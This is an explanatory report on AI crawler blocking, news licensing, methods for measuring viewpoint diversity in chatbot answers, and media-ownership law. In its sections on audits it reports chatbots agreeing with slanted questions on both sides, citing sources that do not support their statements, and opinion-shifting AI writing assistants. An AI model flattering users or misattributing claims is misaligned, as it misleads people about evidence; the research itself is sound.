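By December 2025, 2,613 of the sites had blocked ChatGPT at some point and 2,331 had blocked Perplexity, but only 484 had blocked Claude and 271 had blocked Grok. Gemini had the highest total, 2,871, but it falls to 412 if blocks of Google-Extended are excluded. That setting covers both training and answers, so it is unclear which of the two those publishers meant to refuse.

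The sites that block differ sharply from the rest:

| Kind of site | Share of all 8,082 sites | Share of blocking sites (range over the five platforms) |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 26% | 47–96% |
| Centrist or centre-left | 52% | 75–92% |
| High or very high factual rating | 55% | 85–97% |
| Largest three fifths by search traffic | 60% | 75–95% |
| Smallest fifth | 20% | 0–8% |

Newspapers that depend on subscriptions or advertising probably block AI crawlers because they lose money when a chatbot gives their reporting away. Sites that promote a cause have less reason to block them, because they gain from being quoted anywhere.

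### What remains available

To isolate the effect of blocking, Zhou and colleagues gave each site a fixed weight equal to its share of search traffic in 2022, then recalculated the averages each month without the sites that were blocking AI crawlers. Changes in a platform's ranking or in users' tastes therefore cannot affect these figures.

The pools of sites open to ChatGPT and Perplexity became more concentrated, less factual and further to the right. Gemini's pool also became more concentrated, but its factual score and slant hardly changed. Claude's and Grok's pools changed little because few sites had blocked their crawlers. The shifts are modest, with factual scores staying between about 2.5 and 2.9 on the ten-point scale and slant between about −0.5 and +0.2 across all platforms and months.

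For Perplexity, blocking explains little of the concentration. The HHI of the pool of sites available to it rose only slightly and stayed around 100 or below, while the HHI of the clicks it sent rose from about 260 in its early months to about 590 at the end of 2025. That is equivalent to clicks being split evenly among 17 sites instead of 38. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the cause is how Perplexity selects sources, or what its users ask for and click on. If they are right, most of the concentration would remain even if every newspaper unblocked Perplexity.

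Perplexity's choice of sources also offset some of the loss in quality. The factual score of the clicks it sent worsened much less than that of its pool and stayed better than search's. The slant of those clicks followed the pool's shift to the right more closely.

### What a block does to the site that blocks

Zhou and colleagues estimated the effect of blocking with a difference-in-differences design, using sites that had not blocked Perplexity as the comparison group. They chose Perplexity because SEMrush has the longest record for it and sites blocked it at many different times. The comparison covers 2,309 sites that blocked and 5,427 that never did.

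Monthly referrals fell by an estimated 46 to 48% after a block. Three versions of the estimate gave effects of −0.61, −0.64 and −0.65 on the logarithm of monthly referrals (plus one, so that months with no referrals can count). Converted from logarithms, the smallest effect leaves 54% of referrals (e^−0.61 = 0.54) and the largest leaves 52% (e^−0.65 = 0.52). The two groups moved in parallel in the months before a block, which supports the idea that the block caused the fall.

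A block therefore works, but only about half as well as a publisher might expect. Perplexity-User and the outside crawlers could account for some of the remaining visitors. The method may also distort the size of the fall, because adding one to each visitor count has a large effect on tiny sites. A site that drops from one visitor a month to none has lost all its visitors, but the formula gives a fall of 50%.

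ChatGPT could give a different result, since OpenAI says that it leaves sites out of its search answers altogether if they block OAI-SearchBot.

### Where the lost clicks go

When a site blocks Perplexity, the visitors it would have received may go to other sites. Zhou and colleagues grouped sites by size, factual rating and slant, and measured the share of each site's group, weighted by search traffic, that had blocked Perplexity. They then tested whether a site's referrals rose as that share grew.

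If the blocked share of a site's size group rises by ten percentage points, the site's referrals rise by 52% (the coefficient on log referrals is 4.16, and e^0.416 ≈ 1.52). The same rise among sites with similar factual ratings brings a gain of 17%, and among sites with a similar slant only 4%.

The average for size hides a steep gradient. These are the estimated changes for a ten-point rise within each group:

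| Size group, by 2022 search traffic | Estimated change in a site's referrals |
|---|---|
| Largest fifth | +101% |
| Second | +38% |
| Third | +13% |
| Fourth | +1% |
| Smallest fifth | −14% |

The last figure is uncertain, because another version of the estimate makes it positive. The other results suggest that when a big newspaper blocks Perplexity, other big outlets benefit and village newspapers do not. The weak result for slant matters for the range of views because when a centre-left paper blocks Perplexity, its clicks do not go mainly to other centre-left papers, so a similar voice may not replace it. Sites on the far left and far right lost referrals when similar sites blocked Perplexity.

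The direction of these results is plausible, since the largest fifth of sites already receives about 95% of AI clicks. The size of the gains is harder to believe. If sites with 10% of a group's referrals blocked Perplexity and lost 47% of those referrals, that would free 4.7% of the group's clicks. Shared in proportion among the other sites, those clicks would raise their referrals by about 5%, a tenth of the estimated 52%.

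Part of the gap could arise because the estimate counts every site equally, so a site that goes from two visitors to four counts as having doubled its referrals. Perplexity's growth is another possible cause. As it gained users, large sites would have gained many visitors while tiny ones stayed near zero, and more large sites were blocking crawlers in the same months. The statistical model removes growth common to all sites, but not faster growth among large ones.

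Zhou and colleagues checked their results by shuffling the size, quality and slant labels among the sites 100 times, and the effects then centred on zero. This rules out some kinds of coincidence. But shuffling would also erase a difference in growth between large and small sites, so the check cannot show whether the effects came from blocking or from that difference. The estimate of how much a site loses by blocking is much firmer than the estimate of who gains.

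The data also do not show which publishers have contracts with AI companies. A publisher could block a crawler in robots.txt and still supply its articles through a direct feed, and the study would count it as gone. Some of the large outlets that gained when competitors blocked crawlers may have kept allowing them because an AI company paid them to, in which case their gains would be partly an effect of licensing.

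### Whether publishers will come back

Publishers that block AI crawlers may lose more than the clicks from one chatbot. Zhao and Berman compared publishers that blocked the crawlers with publishers that had not yet blocked them or never did, and found that total traffic fell after a block. The loss of crawler visits does not fully explain the drop. The estimated effect on human visitors alone was negative but imprecise, so it could be small. Few people clicked through from chatbots before May 2024, so Zhao and Berman think the more likely reason for the decline is that fewer people saw the publisher's name in AI answers and later went to its site directly.

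Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024, but Zhou and colleagues doubt that the narrowing of the pool will reverse on its own. A large newspaper can keep blocking crawlers while it negotiates or sues. A small one that nobody has offered a contract must choose between letting AI companies use its work for free and being left out of the answers. Zhou and colleagues' figures suggest that most of the smallest publishers have left their sites open.

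## How to tell whether fewer sources mean fewer viewpoints

Blocking and licensing change which publishers' pages an AI answer system can use. To find out whether readers then see fewer viewpoints, researchers have to analyse the text of the answers. Counting outlets is a poor guide, since ten links may lead to the same agency report and a single summary may omit a disagreement between its sources.

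### What links miss

Many AI answers use journalism without linking to it. For *AI News Audit* (2026), Bridgman and Owen tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on Canadian news in February and March 2026. They asked about 2,267 news stories with web search switched off. When a story fell within the period covered by a model's training, the model showed at least partial knowledge of it in 74% of responses, and 92% of those responses gave no source. So about two thirds of all responses about such stories (0.74 × 0.92 = 0.68) relayed news without giving a source.

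The researchers then switched search on and asked about 140 specific articles. 52% of responses linked to at least one Canadian site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Depending on the model, 54% to 81% of responses covered enough of the original article that many readers would have little reason to open it. ChatGPT was lowest, at 54%, but it "almost never credited the originating newsroom", according to a summary in Nieman Lab's *The Daily Digest* (2026). When asked for the outlet's name, the models gave one in 74% to 97% of cases.

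The first result does not prove that the models learned these stories from Canadian newspapers. They could have learned about the same events from Wikipedia, foreign media or press releases, and Bridgman and Owen claim only that the pattern is consistent with the models having taken in Canadian reporting. Their research centre, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, is also a party to the argument over payment. In *AI News Audit* (2026), a policy page about the test, it accuses AI companies of building their products on Canadian journalism without permission.

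Links can also overstate the number of sources behind an answer. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared each statement in AI answers with the full text of the pages the answer listed. The study covered "deep research" modes, which run many searches and write a long report. You.com's version listed 57 sources per answer on average but cited only about a third of them. In Perplexity's version, 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support in any listed source, compared with 12.5% in GPT-5's. The figures are rough because an AI model did the comparing and its verdicts correlated only moderately with those of human checkers (0.62), but the gap between Perplexity and GPT-5 is too large for that to explain.

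### Coding positions and arguments

The standard method for studying viewpoints in text is content analysis. Researchers split the text into units, such as statements or paragraphs, label each unit from a fixed list, and count the labels. The labels may record positions (for, against or mixed), the arguments for them, or frames, meaning the aspect of an issue that a text emphasises.

The number of viewpoints depends on whether you count positions or arguments. Suppose two newspapers both oppose a carbon tax, one because it would hurt rural drivers and the other because it is too low to cut emissions. They share one position but make two different arguments. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026), a survey of these concepts, suggests testing AI-generated text at each level separately.

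People disagree about labels, so researchers have at least two coders label the same sample and report how well they agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each label half of the statements "for" and half "against", chance alone would give 50% agreement. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. If each instead labels 90% of the statements "for", chance alone would give 82% agreement, and the same 80% yields a kappa slightly below zero. Raw agreement can therefore be high even when the coding is no better than chance, especially when nearly all of the text takes one side.

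Few teams have the resources to code thousands of answers by hand, so most now have an AI model do it and check the model against people. For example, *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) used an existing list of 243 arguments on 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. A professional debater had written the list, with up to seven arguments per side. A small Claude model decided whether each AI response asserted each argument, raised it only to dismiss it, or left it out. The model's kappa with two human annotators was 0.90 and 0.89, compared with 0.85 between the annotators. A model that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other is good enough for counting, although it could still miss the same things they do.

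The simplest score from such data is coverage, the share of the known viewpoints that a text includes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) applies it to AI-written statements meant to bridge groups of lawmakers. In its example, four factions have 5, 4, 2 and 2 members, and a statement that reflects only the two largest has a coverage of 0.5. Those two factions contain 9 of the 13 lawmakers, so a score weighted by size would be 0.69. Coverage is designed to protect small groups, but it also favors longer texts, which have room for more viewpoints.

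Coverage doesn't measure emphasis, since an answer can cover both sides while giving one four developed paragraphs and the other a subordinate clause. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan therefore also measured how many words each argument got, which side came first, and which arguments the model kept when they limited it to 50 words.

### Ofcom's study of headlines

Researchers need a list of arguments before they can code them, and nobody has such a list for a whole month of news. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, shows how much can be measured without one in *Measuring the diversity of news content online* (2025). It obtained a month of browsing records from autumn 2021 for about 8,500 people and collected the headlines of the roughly 58,000 articles they opened on 23 news sites.

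Its method has four steps:

1. A language model turns each headline into 384 numbers, so that headlines with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A second program compresses the 384 numbers to five, which makes the next step much faster.
3. A clustering program groups nearby headlines into topics of at least 50 articles and sets aside those that fit nowhere. It found 106 topics, the largest being the reality show *Married at First Sight*.
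4. For each person, Ofcom calculates the Shannon entropy of the topics they read, which is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is a topic's share of that person's articles.

Entropy is zero if all of someone's articles are on one topic and rises as their reading spreads out. Ten articles on ten topics give 3.3 bits, while eight on one topic and one each on two others give 0.9. Because entropy is biased in small samples, Ofcom excluded anyone who had read fewer than ten articles, which removed more than half of the people. It repeated the analysis with other measures, including the equivalent of the HHI.

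Ofcom then estimated how diversity varies with the way people reach the news. These are its predictions for someone who gets all their online news in one way, with 0 for the least diverse person in the sample and 1 for the most diverse:

| How the person reaches news | Outlet diversity | Topic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from news sites | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Social media | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Search engines | 0.80 | 0.19 |

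People who rely on search have the most varied news diet by outlet but the least varied by topic. This is partly because they search for subjects they already have in mind, while a home page shows them a mixture. Ofcom presents this finding only as an association, but it is strong evidence that counting outlets can make a narrower news diet look more varied. AI answers resemble search in that they also start from a question.

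Ofcom's method measures topics and would miss most differences of opinion. It would probably put "Raise the minimum wage now" and "Raising the minimum wage will cost jobs" in the same cluster. Covering the same topics also does not guarantee covering the same opinions. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared AI-written book reviews with human ones and found that every model covered the subjects people raised considerably better than the perspectives they took. Researchers studying AI answers could use Ofcom's method to find the topics and then code the positions within each one.

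### Measuring the distance between two sets of views

Once researchers have coded positions, they can compare the mix in AI answers with the mix somewhere else, such as the press. The usual tool is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q, with M as the midpoint between them, it is:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ M)

The measure is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose 40% of newspaper articles about a proposal are for it, 35% are against and 25% are mixed, while AI answers about the same proposal are 70% for, 20% against and 10% mixed.

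| Position | Press (P) | Answers (Q) | Midpoint (M) | P log₂(P ÷ M) | Q log₂(Q ÷ M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.550 | −0.184 | 0.244 |
| Against | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.275 | 0.122 | −0.092 |
| Mixed | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.129 | −0.081 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.067 | 0.071 |

The average of 0.067 and 0.071 is about 0.069 bits. Some researchers report the square root, here 0.26, because it behaves like an ordinary distance. Readers comparing two studies need to check which version each one uses, since 0.26 looks like a much larger difference than 0.069.

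The score is also never quite zero in practice. Even 20 answers drawn at random from the press's own mix would differ from it by chance, with an expected score of about 0.02 bits. Small audits should report the score expected from chance alone.

### Choosing what to compare the answers with

The divergence shows how far AI answers are from a reference, and researchers have to choose the reference themselves. Take the answers from the example, which are 70% for, 20% against and 10% mixed, and call their source chatbot A. Chatbot B splits its answers 35/35/30. Here is how the two compare with four invented references:

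| Reference (for/against/mixed) | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The press (40/35/25) | 0.069 | 0.003 | B |
| Public opinion (65/25/10) | 0.003 | 0.077 | A |
| Equal weight for each position | 0.108 | 0.001 | B |
| Expert judgement (90/5/5) | 0.050 | 0.253 | A |

The chatbots are the same in every row. An auditor who compares them with the press would criticise A for favouring the proposal, while one who compares them with opinion polls would criticise B for giving opponents too much space.

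Each reference point has a weakness. The press may itself lean one way, and a researcher has to decide whether "the press" means every outlet or only the large ones. Opinion polls reflect what people already think, which may have been shaped by the news they read. Giving views equal weight creates false balance when the evidence strongly favors one side, as happened in American coverage of global warming. Experts can settle how much a policy would cost but have no special authority on whether it is fair. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* argues that diversity becomes a problem when a measure treats fringe or harmful positions like any others.

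For licensing, the most natural comparison is with the press as a whole, because the worry is that answers lose part of what it publishes. Auditors would learn more by comparing answers with several references and publishing the results side by side.

### RADio and four theories of democracy

The best-developed attempt to justify such choices comes from research on news recommenders. *Recommenders with a mission* proposed five measures of diversity based on democratic theory. In *RADio*, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022) put all five on one scale using the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

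- Calibration compares what a user is shown, by topic and by reading difficulty, with what they have read before.
- Fragmentation compares the news events shown to different users.
- Activation compares how emotional the selected articles are with how emotional the available ones are.
- Representation compares the mix of viewpoints in the selection with the mix in the available articles.
- Alternative voices compares how often the selection features people from minority groups with how often the available articles do.

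Whether a high or a low score is good depends on one's theory of democracy, as Helberger argued, and RADio uses four. The liberal theory puts personal autonomy first, so news should follow users' interests. Under the participatory theory, citizens play an active part and need a fair picture of the views that prevail in society. Under the deliberative theory, people should weigh opposing views calmly and on equal terms. Under the critical theory, news should challenge existing power and give room to people the mainstream ignores.

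| Theory | Calibration (topic) | Fragmentation | Activation | Representation | Alternative voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | low | high | – | – | – |
| Participatory | high | low | medium | mirrors society | medium |
| Deliberative | – | low | low | equal shares | – |
| Critical | – | – | high | inverse of society | high |

The table gives the divergence each theory calls for, and a dash means the theory has no clear requirement. The Representation column contains two of the references from the chatbot example, public opinion and equal weight, plus a third that gives the most room to the least common views. The theories do not settle which reference is right, but an auditor who uses them has to explain the choice.

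RADio needs some adapting for AI answers because it was built for ranked lists of articles. It weights the first item 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on, since people look less at what comes later. The same weighting works for paragraphs. If an answer has one paragraph for a proposal, then one against, then one mixed, the split is even without weights but 55%, 27% and 18% with them, which is probably closer to what a hurried reader takes away.

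When Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested RADio on articles from Microsoft's MSN News, they used crude stand-ins for viewpoints. The Representation metric counted mentions of politicians and parties, and people without a Wikipedia page counted as minority voices. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) later used RADio with news frames, which are closer to viewpoints. RADio's divergence measure also treats all categories as equally different, so replacing a left-wing party with a far-left one changes the score as much as replacing it with a far-right one.

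The Media Pluralism Monitor, run by the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom in Florence, assesses each European Union member state and some candidate countries as a whole. National research teams answer a long questionnaire, which yields risk scores in four areas: fundamental protections such as press freedom, market plurality, political independence and social inclusiveness. AI companies fit best under market plurality, which already covers the power of digital platforms. The lack of licences for local and minority-language media is also relevant to social inclusiveness. But the monitor assesses the conditions in which journalists work rather than the content of the news, so a country could score well even if every chatbot in it gave the same three arguments on migration.

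### One-sided answers to debate questions

DeepTRACE used a simple test of balance. It took 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of contested issues, and phrased them with a slant, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An AI model labelled each statement in the answers as pro, con or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one pro and one con statement.

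| Product, August 2025 | One-sided answers | Statements per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 142 |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 53 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 30 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 69.7% | 35 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 24 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 37 |

Perplexity's standard search gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of the questions. The GPT-5 deep research result may be the most striking, because more than half of its reports didn't include even one statement from each side, despite containing about 140 statements. Deep research also gave one-sided answers to both versions of the same debate, agreeing with the user each time.

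The wording of the questions partly explains the high rates. Someone who asks why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels has asked for reasons on one side, so a list of those reasons answers the question. Some people do ask questions this way, which makes the test realistic for them, but the rates would probably be lower for neutral questions. The systems tested are also more than a year old.

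The yes-or-no score can also be too lenient. An answer with 19 pro statements and one con statement passes, but its divergence from an even split is 0.21 bits, which is closer to the 0.31 bits of an answer with no con statements than to the 0 bits of a balanced one.

Answers to neutral questions still lean to one side, though less strongly. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan asked eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K3, questions such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?" and collected 6,645 usable responses. They placed most topics on a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, an economic scale from left to right, or both. The first argument in a response was libertarian 62.5% of the time on social topics and left-wing 57.3% of the time on economic ones. When the first argument was authoritarian, models raised it only to dismiss it 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.0%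 when it was libertarian.

All eight models leaned the same way in how many arguments they included from each side, which arguments they kept in short answers, and how much space they gave them. The economic result rests on only nine topics. The researchers measured emphasis rather than merit, so a lean could partly reflect one side having better arguments on a given question.

Answer length made a large difference to how many arguments appeared. Even with a limit of 1,000 words, no model asserted more than 58.4% of the listed arguments on average. Only 13% to 22% of arguments appeared reliably at every limit from 50 to 200 words. Many AI answers about news are a paragraph or two, so they will leave out most arguments however many newspapers the system draws on.

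### Different chatbots, same arguments

Switching chatbots changes the sources a user sees more than it changes the arguments. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI essays on the same questions. The human essays came from 195 New York Times debates and 61 forums in the magazine Boston Review. The AI essays came from GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax, which received only the question.

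An AI model extracted the main argument of each essay and compared it with the others in the same debate. An argument was unique if no other essay in its group made substantially the same one. In the newspaper debates, 65.3% of human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments. In the longer Boston Review essays, 78.6% of human arguments and 18.4% of the models' arguments were unique. All five models, when asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar, and the others wrote about religion, advertising or the disorder of suburban life.

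The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Newspaper editors invite people to a debate because they expect them to disagree, so 65.3% is higher than it would be for nine people picked at random. The researchers also reduced each model's essays to one representative argument, which removes variation within a model. Neither choice comes close to explaining the drop from 65.3% to 3.4%.

Asking for variety helped only partly. When Kim and colleagues told the models to make their essays as different as possible, between 45% (GPT) and 82% (Gemini) of main arguments were unique. But a typical model still made only about half of the human writers' arguments, and many of the arguments it added matched none of theirs. Together, the five models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those made by just one. Working from training alone, the models were more likely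 to miss the rare arguments, which a wide range of sources is supposed to supply.

Fetching pages could restore some missing viewpoints if the search finds pages that disagree. Chen and Choi tested this in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (2024). They gave search software contentious questions, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good, and found that the documents it returned covered every known perspective for fewer than half of the questions. Search software ranks pages by how well they match the question, without favoring pages that disagree with those ranked above them.

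More recent tests of AI search mostly count websites. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked three search engines (Google, Bing and Yahoo) and four AI models (GPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok) about 1,901 events in nine countries. The AI models returned less diverse news sources than the search engines. For people searching from their own country in their own language, 41.3% of the search engines' results were domestic news, and the models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. Kerche and colleagues argue that this can narrow the range of perspectives, which is plausible. They also note that international media sometimes contradict a country's mainstream press, so a foreign article can add a viewpoint as well as displace one. Their data cannot show which happens more often.

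### Licences and viewpoints

None of these tests connects the viewpoints in an answer to publishers' contracts. The DeepTRACE, argument salience and argument collapse studies did not compare licensed with unlicensed publishers, and the models in the argument collapse study read no articles. The audits that distinguish OpenAI's partners from other outlets, such as those by Minici and colleagues and the Hamburg researchers, measured which outlets appeared. The Hamburg team also rated those outlets' politics, but such ratings don't establish which views an answer includes, because a centrist newspaper can publish a radical column and a chatbot can leave it out.

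The claim that licensing narrows viewpoints rests on two findings: ChatGPT favours partner outlets, and AI answers contain a narrow range of arguments. The first may not cause the second. Suppose the licensed publishers' articles on a new tax contain six arguments and the whole press contains ten. If the model gives three arguments whichever set it reads, licensing hasn't reduced the number of arguments, though it may have changed which three appear. If the model would give eight after reading the whole press, limiting it to the licensed articles removes at least two.

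An experiment could tell these cases apart. Researchers would store a few weeks of articles on a set of contested issues and have one model answer the same questions twice, once from licensed publishers' articles and once from an equally large random selection of the whole press. They would then code the arguments in the articles and the answers to measure the range each set of publishers offers and how much of it remains in the answers. This would show whether the choice of publishers still affects the range of arguments after a model has summarised the articles, though it would not reproduce ChatGPT, whose ranking software and direct feeds are secret.

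### Effects on what people think

Narrow answers matter most if they change people's opinions or stop them from looking further. In an early experiment, *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had people research contested topics with either a conventional search engine or a chatbot. Chatbot users asked more questions that favoured their own side. This bias grew when the researchers gave the chatbot an opinion that matched the user's. A chatbot given the opposite opinion did little to change people's views.

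This result is hard to reconcile with DeepTRACE's. If people ask chatbots more slanted questions and chatbots tend to accept the slant, the two effects reinforce each other. Licensing more publishers would help only if the system looked for articles that disagreed with the question's slant.

In another experiment, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, using an AI writing assistant that favoured one answer. Both the text and the writers' later survey responses moved towards the assistant's view. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift on other societal issues. These experiments show that AI-generated text can move opinions, but they give little idea of how much an ordinary news answer does. The researchers biased the assistants on purpose, and writing a sentence may commit people to an opinion more than reading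 one does.

The effect of emphasis is still an open question. An answer that includes both sides but opens with one and gives it twice the space would pass most existing tests, and readers may well regard it as balanced. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan have published their responses and labels so other researchers can test how such answers affect readers.

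## Ownership limits, plurality tests and bans on exclusive supply

Broadcasting regulators have mostly regulated the structure of the market rather than counting the arguments that outlets carry. They limit how many outlets one company may own, examine mergers between news organisations, and sometimes stop a supplier from reserving its material for one distributor. The ownership rules rest on the assumption Napoli described, that more independent owners will produce more varied content. Lawmakers wrote all these rules for companies that own stations and newspapers, but AI companies mostly license content from outlets they don't own.

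### American ownership caps

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, has long barred any company from owning television stations that together reach more than 39% of the country's households. Congress chose that figure in 2004, after the FCC tried to raise the limit from 35% to 45%. According to *FCC Media Ownership Rules* (Goldfarb, 2006), the FCC counted ultra-high frequency (UHF) stations as reaching only half the households in their market. A company that owned only UHF stations could therefore reach 78% of the country's households.

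The cap is based on how many households a company's stations could reach, whether or not anyone watches. This measure would be useless for AI because any household with an internet connection can open ChatGPT, Gemini or a chatbot that nobody uses, so all of them would have the same reach.

The cap may soon be gone. The FCC voted 2–1 on 6 August 2026 to repeal it from 11 January 2027 and to judge large deals one by one. In its final rule, the FCC (2026) argues that Congress told it in 2004 only to "modify its rules", which left it free to modify them again. In her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2026) replies that Congress set the cap and only Congress can change it. Opponents have sued in two federal appeals courts and asked one of them to suspend the repeal, according to Jacobson (2026), in *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*. The opponents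 include trade groups for cable and other pay-television companies, which pay stations to carry them and so have commercial reasons to fear bigger owners.

Local limits on radio and television ownership are also under review. The think tank ICLE, which wants the FCC to repeal them, points to a federal appeals court ruling that the FCC may loosen such rules in its regular reviews but not tighten them. An American ownership cap for AI companies would almost certainly need a new law.

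### The Diversity Index of 2003

In 2003 the FCC wanted to replace its ban on owning a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same city with limits that applied only where viewpoint diversity was at risk. To find those places, it built the Diversity Index, an adaptation of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which measures market concentration. The FCC called its index "consumer-centric" because it drew on a survey of where Americans got their news.

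The survey weights were 33.8% for broadcast television, 24.9% for radio, 20.2% for daily newspapers, 12.5% for the internet and 8.6% for weekly newspapers. The FCC then divided each medium's weight equally among its outlets in a city. New York had 23 television stations, so each got 4.3% of television's weight, or about 1.5% of the whole market. The FCC added together the shares of outlets with the same owner. ABC's one television station and four radio stations in New York had a combined share of 3.12%. Squaring that share, as in the HHI, added about 9.7 points to the city's score.

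Cities with five television stations scored 911 on average, and a merger between a newspaper and one station raised that score by 223. The FCC prohibited all such combinations in cities with three stations or fewer and allowed them all in cities with nine or more. In cities with four to eight stations, it prohibited only combinations of a newspaper and two television stations.

A federal appeals court sent the limits back to the FCC in June 2004, in *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC*. It accepted the HHI as a starting point but objected to three things the FCC had done with it:

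- Equal shares gave absurd results. A community college's television station in the New York market counted for 1.5%, while The New York Times and its radio station together counted for 1.4%.
- The FCC counted the internet but left out cable, although most local news online came from the websites of newspapers and television stations that the index already included.
- The limits did not follow from the scores. In cities with five stations, the FCC allowed a newspaper to combine with one television station and half the permitted number of radio stations, which added 393 points. It prohibited the newspaper with two television stations, which added 376.

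The first fault could easily recur with chatbots. Suppose a future index gave AI answers a weight of 30%, and five chatbots had 70, 10, 10, 5 and 5% of the use. If the index treated the chatbots as equal, each would have 6% of the market and together they would add 180 points to the index. Their actual shares, from 21% down to 1.5%, would add about 464.

The court's point about the internet is harder to apply. It reasoned that a website that republishes a newspaper's work adds no independent viewpoint, which would mean that an AI summary of a Guardian article adds none either. But the court also said that media outlets contribute to diversity by gathering news in one place and judging what is interesting or important, and AI answer systems do both. An index could reasonably treat ChatGPT as a separate voice or divide its weight among the outlets it draws on, and the two methods would produce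 very different scores.

Evidence also conflicted on whether owners determine viewpoints. A study for the FCC compared ten newspapers with television stations that had the same owner. In half of the pairs, the newspaper's slant on the 2000 presidential election differed noticeably from the station's. The study did not include separately owned pairs, so it could not show how much difference to expect without a common owner.

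### Germany's 30% presumption

Under Germany's State Media Treaty, the law presumes that a company has dominant power over opinion if its television channels attract 30% of viewers on average over a year, or 25% if the company is also strong in related media markets. A company over the threshold can sell holdings or take other steps, such as giving airtime to independent producers. If it does neither, regulators can withdraw broadcasting licences.

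The Commission on Concentration in the Media (KEK) makes these assessments, and in 2006 it tried to include other media as well as television. Axel Springer wanted to buy the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1, which had about 22% of viewers. The KEK converted Springer's newspapers, magazines and websites into equivalent television shares, counting each percentage point of newspaper readership as two thirds of a point of television audience, and arrived at a combined share of about 42%. It opposed the deal, and German courts later found the decision unlawful. Extending the rule to AI would require a similar rate for converting chatbot answers into television viewing.

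The rule does not currently apply to AI companies. *Digital Monopolies* (2025), a University of Cologne article that calls for tougher media law, explains that the sanctions work by withdrawing licences, which online platforms don't need.

The KEK also publishes shares of a wider "market of opinion" that covers several media. In the latest figures in *Germany* (Rathke, Reiss and Ketteman, 2025), the public broadcaster ARD leads with 20.3%, followed by Bertelsmann with 11.0%, ZDF, also a public broadcaster, with 7.4%, and Axel Springer with 6.8%. These are shares by owner, so they can't show that Welt.de has far more weight in ChatGPT than its owner, Axel Springer, has in the country. Rathke and colleagues call the lack of concentration rules for large platforms a crucial gap. In December 2025 the German states were drafting a treaty on digital media, with rules on algorithmic transparency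 and on AI in the distribution of news.

### The British test for media mergers

Britain sets no fixed percentage limit on newspaper ownership. A minister can intervene in a media merger on public interest grounds under the Enterprise Act 2002. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) then reports on competition and Ofcom on the public interest, and the minister decides whether to order a longer investigation. Two of the grounds concern plurality. One is the need for enough variety of views in each news media market, and the other is the need for enough different people to control the media that serve each audience.

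The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, used both in February 2026 when the Daily Mail's owner, DMGT, tried to buy the Telegraph (Parallel Parliament, 2026). DMGT would have owned more than half of the daily newspaper market (Press Gazette, *Axel Springer ousts DMGT with deal to buy Telegraph for 575m*). Axel Springer, which had a much smaller British business, then made its own offer. Nandy chose not to intervene in that sale, which was due to complete on 30 June (Tobitt, 2026, *Axel Springer promises 'AI-powered transformation' as it completes Telegraph deal*). In November she intervened in Sky's planned purchase of ITV's broadcasting business, partly because of concerns about plurality of views (Telecompaper, *Sky, ITV merger referred for public interest, competition investigation*).

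The Telegraph's sale to Axel Springer shows that the test can miss influence gained through AI answers. Axel Springer has contracts with OpenAI and Microsoft, and its German titles are unusually visible in ChatGPT. If the Telegraph joins the OpenAI contract, it may become more visible there too, which would give Axel Springer influence over British readers that its share of newspaper sales would not reflect.

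### The Lords report and the government's reply

In *The future of news* (November 2024), the UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found Ofcom's media ownership and merger rules "poorly suited to this evolving environment". Ofcom's frameworks focused largely on print and broadcasting, while AI summaries suggested that technology companies were increasingly acting as publishers. The committee worried that small outlets without licensing deals would struggle to reach readers, and that large ones would come to depend on a few AI companies. It thought a technology company might one day buy a news outlet to secure a supply of journalism. It recommended extending the ownership rules to online intermediaries, such as news aggregators and search engines, and suggested that Parliament could include only the largest.

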